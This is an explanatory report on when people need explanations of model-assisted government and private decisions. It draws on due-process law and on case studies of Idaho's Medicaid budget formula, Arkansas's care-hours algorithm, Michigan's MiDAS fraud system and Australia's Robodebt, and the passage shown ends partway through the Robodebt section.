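# Which Decisions Need Model Explanations: Evidence from Contested AI-Assisted Rulings

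## What counts as an explanation, and who needs one?

Courts, welfare agencies, lenders, insurers and employers use models to help make decisions about people. A model is any formula or program that turns facts about a person into a score, a category or a recommendation, from a points table that fits on one page to a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. An AI-assisted ruling is a decision about someone that takes a model's output into account. People have challenged such rulings before judges, regulators and appeal boards, and a frequent complaint is that nobody could tell them the reasons for the decision. In response, lawyers and philosophers have proposed a right to explanation, and computer scientists have developed methods for producing explanations. They disagree about what an explanation is and how often the lack of one is the real problem.

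Suppose a lender rejects a woman's mortgage application and tells her that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference (an example adapted from Taylor (2023), *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*). That reason may be all she wants. But she might also want the general rule, including how the lender weighs loan history against income and debt, and where the cut-off lies. She might want to see the data, because the lender could accurately explain how it treated the data and still have used a namesake's file by mistake. An engineer would look for the cause inside the model, the calculations that led from a blank field to a low score. Someone who knew all of this could still ask what justifies using the model. Taylor asks whether loan history counts because it shows how people handle debt or because it goes along with being well off, and the woman couldn't tell which from the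 refusal letter.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation more narrowly, as an answer to at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently or two different-looking ones the same. An answer about changing a factor is a counterfactual explanation. One that compares the result with another, such as a neighbor's or last year's, is contrastive. Neither requires following every step of the computation, just as explaining a loan officer's decision doesn't require tracing signals through the officer's neurons. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, one can rerun the model with only the race changed and see whether the decision is different. This is harder when the model has no field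 for race but can infer it from other data.

A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate method builds afterward by probing the model, without reading it off the model itself. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose checking these accounts by comparing predictions. The explainer's simple rule should agree with the model on the applicant and on applicants whose details differ slightly. An advantage of this test is that anyone with access to both the rule and the model can measure the agreement. But it is weaker than requiring full faithfulness, where the explanation names what actually produced the output, because a simple rule can match the model's predictions on similar cases and still reach them in a different way.

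### Who is asking

The affected person usually has to decide by a deadline whether to accept the decision, appeal it, or change something and apply again. She depends on the notice, which tells her what the decision is, why it was made, and how to challenge it. The explanation she needs can be simple enough to give without any science of neural networks. After Indiana automated part of its welfare system, applicants received denials for "failure to cooperate." *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) includes a state senator's remark that in the old days they could have called a caseworker and found out which paper or signature was missing.

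An official who relies on a model, by contrast, needs to know when to stop relying on it, which requires some understanding of what the model leaves out and which cases it handles badly. Officials do not always have this understanding. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, report that Arkansas administrators admitted in court that they did not know how their own home-care algorithm worked.

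A reviewing court asks whether the decision rested on a lawful rule and on evidence, so it needs a record of the inputs, the rule in force when the decision was made, the output and the reasons. Calo and Citron note that older benefit systems often lacked such audit trails, which made their decisions hard to challenge. A human official can at least try to reconstruct her reasons when someone sues, however unreliably, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide in advance to store the reasons for a software decision.

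Regulators look at many decisions together, because some discrimination is visible only across many cases. US employment regulators, for example, treat it as a warning sign when a hiring procedure selects a protected group at less than about four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They can compare these rates without an explanation of any individual rejection.

The developer has to find the fault and repair it, so after learning that race changed the outcome, they still need to know whether the training data or the algorithm was responsible. Interpretability, the research that studies a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, bears most directly on this question. A litigant may never need the answer. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, showing that race played an improper role is a legally sufficient explanation, whatever caused it.

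### Recourse, contestation and evidence

A person affected by a decision may want recourse, contestation, or both. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. Contestation means showing that the decision already made was wrong and getting it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiring model that rejects a man called Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is useful advice if he means to apply again. He would also have got the job if he were white. He can't use that as advice, but it gives him strong grounds for demanding that the employer revoke the decision.

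Both statements are accurate, so an employer can disclose only the one about experience without lying, which is why the distinction between recourse and contestation matters in practice. Advice on recourse assumes that both sides are acting in good faith and that the decision was sound. Contestation is adversarial, because the person suspects an error and has to find it herself, while the institution may prefer that she not find it. The facts that help her contest a decision are also mostly different from those that help with recourse, since the traits a decision-maker is forbidden to use, such as race or age, tend to be ones that nobody can change.

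A person can also contest a decision without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a string of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red," the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Nobody had explained the rejections to Behm, but the score, which he learned by luck, was enough evidence to start a case. Evidence access, the ability to see inputs, outputs, logic or comparable cases or to test the system, can therefore replace an explanation as well as accompany one. Vredenburgh, who discusses the case, replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father. Told only "red," they would not have known what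 the score meant or that using it might be unlawful.

### The legal minimum

Two Supreme Court cases about benefits set the constitutional minimum for government decisions in the United States. In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a person's welfare payments once a caseworker raised doubts and a supervisor agreed. The supervisor sent the recipient a letter with the reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, in writing only. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the majority held that this procedure was not enough.

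The explanation was not what troubled them. They found no constitutional fault in the content or form of the city's notice, because the letter and a talk with the caseworker together told recipients the factual and legal basis of the department's doubts. The fatal gap was that recipients could not appear before the official who decided, speak to him, or question the witnesses against them. One plaintiff, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction. He maintained that he did not use drugs. By the time he sued he knew the reason perfectly well, and what he lacked was someone to whom he could show that it was false. (The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, with the factual dispute still open.)

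Before benefits were cut off, the Court required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance for the recipient to answer in person and confront adverse witnesses, and a lawyer if the recipient could find one. The decision-maker had to be impartial, decide on the rules and the evidence from the hearing, and briefly state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on. The majority thought a complete record and a comprehensive opinion would mainly serve later judicial review.

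Six years later the Court declined to extend this to disability insurance. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, it set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution demands:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
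- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability payments did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected wrongly losing them to cause less hardship than losing welfare, though it conceded that a final decision after a hearing could take more than a year. The issue was mostly medical, and doctors can report their findings well in writing. Before stopping payments, the agency also gave each recipient its tentative assessment, its reasons and a summary of the evidence, and let him see the whole file. Eldridge had written back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. On balance, the Court found that a hearing after payments stopped was enough.

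Together, the cases give explanation a limited but definite role. In *Goldberg*, good reasons could not make up for the missing hearing, but in *Mathews*, good reasons and an open file helped the government justify not holding an early one. Under the second *Mathews* factor, one can also investigate how many errors an explanation would catch that the existing procedure misses, and value it accordingly. Pasquale's *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) objects that courts applying the test have often neglected claimants' dignity. In all but trivial or routine cases, Pasquale would guarantee a chance to state one's case, a human judge, an explanation and an appeal.

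Neither decision binds private lenders or employers, who must give the explanations that particular statutes require. For example, US credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh thinks people are owed more than this, and by private institutions too. Her argument rests on informed self-advocacy: the ability to put one's interests to those who make the rules, to plan one's conduct around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. She argues that when people cannot realistically avoid an institution, its power over them is legitimate and fair only if they can do these things. Opaque rules and models take this ability away. She concludes that people have a right to explanations, because explanations protect the ability better than the alternatives do, without too great a burden.

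The right is less demanding than it sounds. Decision-makers would owe a high-level account of the relevant rules, the reasons for them, and general facts about what conduct tends to satisfy them. They would not usually have to explain what caused a model to reach a particular decision. Vredenburgh limits the right this way because most readers could not follow a detailed explanation, a simple one may be useless, and tailoring one to each person would cost too much. She proposes providing free experts, modeled on welfare caseworkers. She also cautions that an explanation of a benefit denial cannot overturn it if there is no appeals process.

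Taylor doubts that explanations can deliver these benefits. Complex systems may not yield reliable information about which factors made the difference. People often want a justification, and Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for one is like asking a cloud why it rained. Meeting the demand would also require a level of scrutiny that nobody ever applied to bank managers. Taylor would instead judge automated decisions by their outcomes. The cloud objection seems less serious than it first appears, since a lender chose the model and can be asked why. Judging by outcomes is a stronger proposal and may be right for a regulator, but it does little for the woman who was refused a mortgage. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe, statistics on a system's overall performance cannot settle who was at fault in a particular decision.

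Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the objection that matters most here in *No right to an explanation*. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but hold that such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right. That is partly a claim about frequency, so evidence can bear on it. Evidence about frequency would not answer Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), who base their case against opaque systems in *What we owe to decision-subjects* on duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they judge, because a decision-maker can breach such a duty and still reach the correct result.

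One can also leave rights aside and ask when an explanation is worth the effort of providing it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people generally demand one when three conditions are met. First, the decision affects someone other than the person who made it. Second, knowing that the decision was wrong has some value, because someone can compensate for the error or avoid repeating it. Third, there is some reason to suspect an error, such as improper inputs (a surgeon who consults the phase of the moon), a result that makes no sense, or a decision-maker who is distrusted because they stand to gain. The conditions trade off, so less suspicion is needed when the injury is grave and fixable. When the conditions aren't met, statistical evidence may serve better, or in rare cases a mathematical proof that the system follows its rules.

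The condition about suspicion is the problematic one, because a person who sees only her own refusal has little basis for suspecting anything. Behm had none until his friend spoke up. *Goldberg* avoids this problem by requiring that every recipient get reasons before the cut-off, whether or not they suspect anything.

### What disputes can show

Actual disputes over AI-assisted rulings offer a way to test these positions. For each dispute, it helps to ask what the person could not learn, whether learning it changed the result, and whether an easier remedy would have achieved the same thing. That remedy might be a copy of the file, a corrected entry, a hearing, or an audit that spares each victim from having to prove her own case. DeJesus's problem was the lack of a hearing. Behm's is harder to classify because one word from a friend led to a complaint but did not establish why he scored as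 he did or whether the test had anything to do with the job.

Disputes are a badly skewed sample, though. The welfare officials in *Goldberg* argued that most recipients accepted termination without a challenge. The parties in *Mathews* quoted reversal rates from 3.3 percent overall to 58.6 percent for reconsidered decisions that people went on to appeal. Even the high figure does not measure the agency's original mistakes, because claimants could add new evidence at any stage, and about 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases involved fresh medical examinations. People with lawyers, or lawyers in the family, are more likely to appear in the record, and so are failures too strange to overlook. An error that nobody notices leads to no dispute, and people who receive no explanation are probably among the least likely to notice one. Counting lawsuits therefore cannot establish how rare Karlan and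 Kugelberg's cases are, but a well-documented dispute can still show how an error stayed hidden and what brought it to light.

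## What did explanations reveal when formulas set people's benefits?

In Idaho, Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for Americans with low incomes or disabilities, pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. A formula sets each participant's annual budget. In the fall of 2011, many of the budgets dropped. The state's letters gave the new amount but no reason for it, and in January 2012 twelve participants sued. Their case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, became a class action on behalf of everyone in the program, and more than thirteen years later the parties were still arguing over how to carry out their settlement. Judges examined the letters, the formula and the appeals process, so the record shows fairly clearly which problems an explanation could have solved.

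### How Idaho calculated a budget

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described the method. An assessor working for a state contractor visited the participant, talked to a guardian or relative, and looked at the medical records. She then ticked boxes on a six-page form, the Inventory of Individual Needs. Under toileting, for example, she chose between "independent," "supervision," "assistance" and "total support." She copied the answers into a spreadsheet, and software attached a dollar amount to each, which she didn't need to know to do her job.

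Every calculation started from a fixed sum called the constant. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the budget for 2011–12 began like this:

| Step | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 | $21,286.07 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 | $30,167.94 |

The software kept adding and subtracting until it reached K.C.'s assigned budget. This is an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. The spreadsheet contained the calculation itself, so nobody needed a separate method to reconstruct it.

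Another rule made the result harder to predict. If the calculated budget differed from the previous year's by more than 25 percent, the department replaced it with a preset lower or upper figure. The department gave an example with a calculated budget of $40,800, a lower figure of $24,000 and an upper one of $57,600. A person who had $62,000 the year before would get $57,600, a smaller cut than the formula alone would have made. But a person who had $32,000 the year before would get $24,000, a cut of $8,000, even though the formula calculated their needs at $8,800 more than the previous year's budget. Someone who had $33,000 would be within the 25 percent limit and receive the full $40,800.

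### Why the judge rejected the spreadsheet

The 2011 letters contained none of this. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit recounted that they mentioned the inventory and a review of the case file, then gave a dollar figure. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says in its summary, also titled *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the department refused to disclose the formula, claiming it was a trade secret. The lawsuit alleged cuts of as much as 40 percent, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

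Winmill temporarily stopped the cuts in February 2012. In March the two sides agreed to an injunction that restored the plaintiffs' services and barred reductions until the department offered a fair hearing and a court-approved notice. The department then proposed a much fuller notice that included the completed inventory, the participant's spreadsheet with the dollar amounts, and a cover sheet on how to read them. If transparency means disclosing the model, this notice was close to fully transparent.

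Winmill turned it down that August. He used the example of a plaintiff called K.S., whose budget had dropped by about a fifth, from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66. The department argued that participants could find the reason for a cut by comparing this year's papers with last year's. Winmill compared K.S.'s two spreadsheets and could not find it. K.S.'s needs did not seem to have changed. The form had changed, which made the comparison harder, and the state might also have changed what it paid for nursing, medication and transportation across the whole system. The department did not rebut the K.S. example.

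The appeals court's account suggests a likely cause, the department's July 2011 revision of the formula to reflect participants' living situations. The revision changed the weights, dropped some variables (including whether a person needed help with mobility), and cut the constant from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. People lost less than the fall in the constant, because the new formula gave some of the money back under other headings, as it did with K.C.'s $8,881.87. Neither court worked out how much of K.S.'s cut came from the revision.

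K.S. had the answer to "why $34,218.66?" and needed the answer to "why $34,218.66, when last year it was $42,887.07?" That is a request for a contrastive explanation, and a list of coefficients doesn't supply one. The department could have produced it by running last year's answers through this year's formula:

- **The state's part of the change** is the result of that run minus last year's budget.
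- **The participant's part of the change** is this year's budget minus the result of that run.

The two parts add up to the whole change, so if K.S.'s answers were the same in both years, the participant's part is zero and the formula accounts for the entire cut. The method is imperfect because a new formula may need an answer that nobody recorded the year before. When both the answers and the weights have changed, the split also depends somewhat on which one changes first in the calculation. Still, an agency that holds both formulas can calculate the split far more easily than a participant with two printouts whose categories don't match.

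Winmill asked for an explanation in words rather than algebra, but he made the same distinction. A notice had to briefly summarize any changes in the person's condition or circumstances that affected the budget, and any changes in the system, including new coefficients, new formulas and moves between budget levels under the 25 percent rule. An assessor could explain the personal changes. A former assessor gave the example of a guardian reporting that the participant could now do laundry with supervision. Only department officials could explain the changes to the system. The department objected to the cost.

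The two kinds of reason call for different challenges. A sister who reads that her brother can now do his own laundry can come to a hearing and say that he can't. If the state has lowered what it pays for hearing loss, no evidence about the brother will help, and the family has to challenge the rule. A hearing in Idaho would not have helped them do that, because hearing officers could uphold a decision or send it back to the department but could not change a budget. With a contrastive explanation, people would at least have known whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

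The appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015, holding that a notice must give reasons in enough detail for the person to prepare a response. By then Winmill had rejected a second proposed notice with the same flaw. In 2016 he rejected a third because of a checkbox for assessors to confirm that they had "observed or verified" a change. An assessor who relied entirely on someone else's remark could tick the box without naming that person. A participant whose budget fell because he had supposedly become better at dressing himself would not know whose account to dispute. Winmill suggested separate boxes, with a space to explain how the assessor had verified the change. Both sides agreed that the notice did not have to attach the evidence itself.

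### What the data showed

Meanwhile, the participants' lawyers were investigating the formula. They used their own expert and questioned department staff under oath. Their findings, which Winmill reviewed in the district court's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), were about the tool as a whole and could not have appeared in anyone's letter.

The department had built the tool using 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that listed a participant's budget as $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. Nobody at the department found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that crucial assessment answers were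 missing.

The department replied that 733 records were still enough for statistical significance. Even if they were, the sample would be biased if the missing records differed from the ones that remained. The department's own research analyst, Derrick Snow, found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in record-keeping there. Winmill added that so many known errors were evidence of unknown ones and of poor quality control.

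A program manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants might need a higher budget than the one calculated, given their level of need, and Snow put the share at up to 10 percent. In a program of about 3,600 people, that is about 540 people by the first estimate and up to 360 by the second. Staff could only estimate because the department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. The department also knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. The program manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit. The department countered that the average participant spent less than the authorized amount. Winmill answered that averages do not negate specifics, and he was right, since a formula can give most people slightly too much and still leave some without enough care.

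Under a reconsideration process that the state had since abolished, reviewers looked at each person's situation and raised the formula's budget in 62 percent of cases. This is not an error rate for the whole program, since people presumably asked for reconsideration when they had reason to think their budget was too low.

Only an informal review remained, under a standard the legislature had adopted in 2011. Managers could raise a budget only for the participant's "health and safety," a phrase nobody had defined. The program manager used her own judgment, and people whose requests failed did not learn why. Here a plain statement of the rule and the reasons would have directly helped participants, who had to guess what evidence to bring.

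Many participants could not have used even a perfect notice without help. Some 859 had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator who had helped with appeals, testified that most of her clients could not read the notice and that none could prepare a case without a lot of help. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that people with no family, guardian or volunteer got their appeals filed, the program manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

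Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their benefits, violating due process. He ordered the department to submit plans to improve and regularly test the tool, to define "health and safety," to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut, and to make available the booklet that assessors used for scoring.

The injunction had restored the participants' money years before this, about $30 million of assistance a year according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. The missing reasons gave the court its legal ground for keeping the cuts on hold, but no explanation had yet helped anyone, because by March 2016 the department had not produced a notice that Winmill would accept. Records, depositions and expert analysis exposed the bad data. Winmill awarded the participants'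 lawyers $400,234.26 for four years of work and refused to deduct the hours they had spent investigating the tool. A proper letter to K.S. in 2011 would not have revealed the $24 million record, but it could have shown, at little cost, that the state had changed its formula while K.S.'s needs had stayed the same. A lawyer who read that would have known where to start investigating.

### The secret manual

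A separate problem concerned the formula's inputs, which came from an assessment booklet. Assessors scored participants on about 17 pages of prompts, such as whether someone "copies a circle from an example," and transferred the scores by hand to worksheets. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The department let participants look at the questions and responses but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the department provide the booklet for hearings, because a publisher held the copyright. Winmill observed that this made it impossible to prove a scoring error. He thought a protective order and access to only the necessary pages could address most of the publisher's concerns.

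In the settlement that followed, approved by Winmill in January 2017, the department agreed to develop a new budget tool. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale (SIS-A), an assessment from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. The assessor and the participant discuss 49 items and rate the type, frequency and daily amount of support each one requires, on scales from 0 to 4. The district court's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2023) describes a proposed notice that would have listed every item and rating, along with the scoring key. The notice would also have shown the services the department assumed a person at that level would use, their hourly rates, and the multiplication that produced the budget.

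A mailed explanation of a calculation is unlikely to be much more complete than this. The participants' lawyers also wanted the user's manual, because it contains the instructions assessors are supposed to follow. They asked that participants get it only if they requested it after a cut in benefits and signed an acknowledgment of the copyright. The department reasonably replied that participants already received the rating standards during the interview, and that assessors tried to agree on each rating with them before moving on. The association refused to give participants the manual "under any circumstances," although it sold copies on its website.

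Magistrate Judge Candy Dale sided with the participants in August 2023. The ACLU of Idaho's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023) quotes her conclusion that withholding the information even during appeals "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process." Her remedy was fairly modest, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The parties were to plan for conditional disclosure when a cut raised concerns about how an assessor had administered the scale. If they couldn't agree, they could use substitutes, such as independent trained assessors with access to the manual. Either option would let a participant check whether a rating of 1 should have been a 2. Even a faithful account of the arithmetic can't do that, because the arithmetic takes the ratings as given.

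The ruling on the manual led the association to stop working with Idaho, and the department had to start again. Winmill wrote in the district court's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) that the ruling "ended up derailing the settlement." He did not blame the department for choosing the SIS-A, since a working group that included the participants' lawyers had reviewed the options and nobody seems to have thought to ask about the manual. But he held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, because it had postponed the new tool on its own when it could have asked him for an extension or sought funding to run both assessments for a time.

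A court-appointed special master is supervising the work and helping the two sides find another tool. According to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), the state was back to "square one" in January 2026. The overview also gave lawmakers the option of withdrawing money they had set aside in 2022 for the settlement's new services. Until a replacement is ready, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, as promised in the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. Idaho never put the SIS-A budgets into effect, so no participant has used the manual to appeal one, and no one knows how many mistakes it would have helped them find.

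### Arkansas

Arkansas lost in court because of what it had failed to tell the public, and it reinstated the formula within days. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two home-care programs, one for adults with physical disabilities and one for frail older people. It also began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups to set the hours of attendant care, meaning help with daily tasks. Nurses had previously set the hours at their discretion, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The new algorithm sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could no longer adjust the result.

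Seven recipients sued in January 2017. They and the other plaintiffs in the state supreme court case alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours of care a week to about 32. The trial court temporarily barred the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, and the supreme court upheld the order later that year. It also held that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. As in Idaho, a court order protected the plaintiffs' care while the dispute over the algorithm continued.

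The winning argument concerned only public notice. An Arkansas agency must notify the public before adopting a rule, and the department's notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change in how the state assessed people. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. He did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate, or whether any recipient had received an adequate reason for a cut. The officials who had admitted they did not understand the algorithm might have struggled to give an adequate reason.

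A defect in public notice is easy to repair. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the department proposed an emergency rule and a legislative council approved it the same week. The state supreme court later overturned a contempt order against the department. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" Griffen's ruling by going to the legislature, the newspaper reported. A federal Medicaid official told the state in an email quoted by the newspaper that it could not go back to allocating hours at nurses' discretion and that the federal agency would not approve a subjective method.

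The public got a say the second time. Disabled recipients testified that the algorithm had left them with too few hours, and the public health committees of both legislative chambers recommended against the new rules. So everyone involved knew what the algorithm was and what it did to people, but the subcommittee in charge still let the rules through. Kim Hammer, one of its chairmen, declared them "reviewed and approved," according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and told the recipients that this was "not the system we want" for Arkansans with disabilities.

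## Would explanations have stopped the mass errors in fraud and debt detection?

Governments have used software to decide who had cheated or been overpaid, and some of these systems wrongly accused tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. The faulty rules in Michigan and Australia were simple enough to explain in a sentence or two, though critics often blame opaque algorithms. The agencies' letters left out that explanation, which made the errors harder to fight. But officials also kept applying the rules after lawyers and outside experts had objected to them.

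### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared employers' records with what claimants had told the agency. Judge David Lawson described what happened after a mismatch in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020):

1. The software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire.
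2. If she did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by mail, the default result was a finding of intentional fraud.
3. If she did answer, certain choices led to the same finding, even when she indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
4. The software sent notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the state could seize her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

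Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." It followed decision trees the agency had written, and it could not determine whether someone had intended to deceive.

Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer told the agency that she had quit voluntarily, which would have disqualified her. In May 2014 the software posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she did not reply. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, made up of $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount. She learned the full sum from her credit report, after a lawyer suggested she might need to file for bankruptcy.

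One notice gave Cahoo the agency's reason for thinking it had overpaid her. The other, about fraud, read, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits" to which she was not entitled. In the same court's second *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* opinion (2021), Lawson found the fraud notice inadequate because it gave a conclusion without any allegations for Cahoo to dispute. The notice also didn't faithfully explain the finding, which the agency had reached by treating her unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent. If the notice had stated this, she could have objected without knowing anything about software.

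The questionnaire was worse because it referred to "a question of eligibility" without giving the agency's grounds for suspicion or warning that silence would count as fraud. An older form had included that warning. The agency's consultants had recommended making clear that the inquiry was about fraud, stating the possible penalty, and having an examiner review the software's recommendations, but the agency did none of this. Lawson thought a basic reason would have been easy to add because staff only had to edit a standard form.

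Better wording would not have reached everyone. Someone had logged in to Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, but she could not say whether she had read the questionnaire. The agency mailed another plaintiff's questionnaire to an address she had left in 2011. A rule that treats a missing reply as fraud will produce findings against people who never open their mail, however clear the letter is. The agency switched off the automatic findings in August 2015. Trained staff then investigated each case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information.

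### What Michigan's review found

The best-known figure for MiDAS's errors is 93 percent, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), but it covers only the first cases the state reexamined. The completed review was much larger. The agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency had handled the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
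|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 reversals. The reversal rates show how seldom the agency had grounds for the accusation and the penalty. They do not measure how many people owed nothing, because in most of the reversed cases the person had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The second row also reflects poorly on human involvement, although staff could use the same decision trees as the software, so they did not necessarily provide an independent check.

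Nobody had appealed any of the cases in the table. Appeals had resolved another 4,955, about 7 percent of the combined total. Unjustified decisions were therefore neither rare nor scattered here. That does not refute Karlan and Kugelberg's objection to a right to explanation, though, because Michigan found these errors by reviewing its own files. The audit also helped people who had missed the letter or the deadline.

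An earlier progress report, the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of these, or nearly 5,000 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of its 13 weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't.

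Some people inside the agency had seen problems earlier. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policies and procedures group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded." Lawson still let the claims against Geskey continue because there was enough evidence that he had played a part in approving the notices. The state also had a financial stake in the penalties. The fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

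Explanation mattered less in the lawsuits than Lawson's criticism of the notices might suggest. In 2023 the federal appeals court granted immunity to Geskey and the agency's former director. Its opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and all had stopped receiving benefits before the fraud findings. The agency had sent them notices and a chance to appeal months or years before taking any money. *Goldberg* concerned people whose current payments were about to stop, and the judges found no precedent that clearly condemned the notices in the four plaintiffs' different situation.

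Plaintiffs in another case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, won compensation under the state constitution. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* recounts that Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages for violations of it. A $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people received final approval in January 2024, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency had initially estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected, MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported. Much of the gap is due to a cutoff date in a 2019 ruling, which no explanation of MiDAS could have changed. The ruling limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015,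 according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australia made the averaging error on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme compared annual income in tax records with the income people had reported while receiving welfare. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and in many cases the government estimated those earnings by dividing the annual income by 26.

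Consider someone who works for half the year and then loses her job:

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Working, no benefits | Unemployed, on benefits |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |

She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the calculation assigns her A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 over the 13 fortnights. Under a simplified benefit rule in which payments fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the government would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$200 each fortnight and bill her for A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

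Averaging is harmless for someone with the same pay all year. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, pointed out that people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady pay. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

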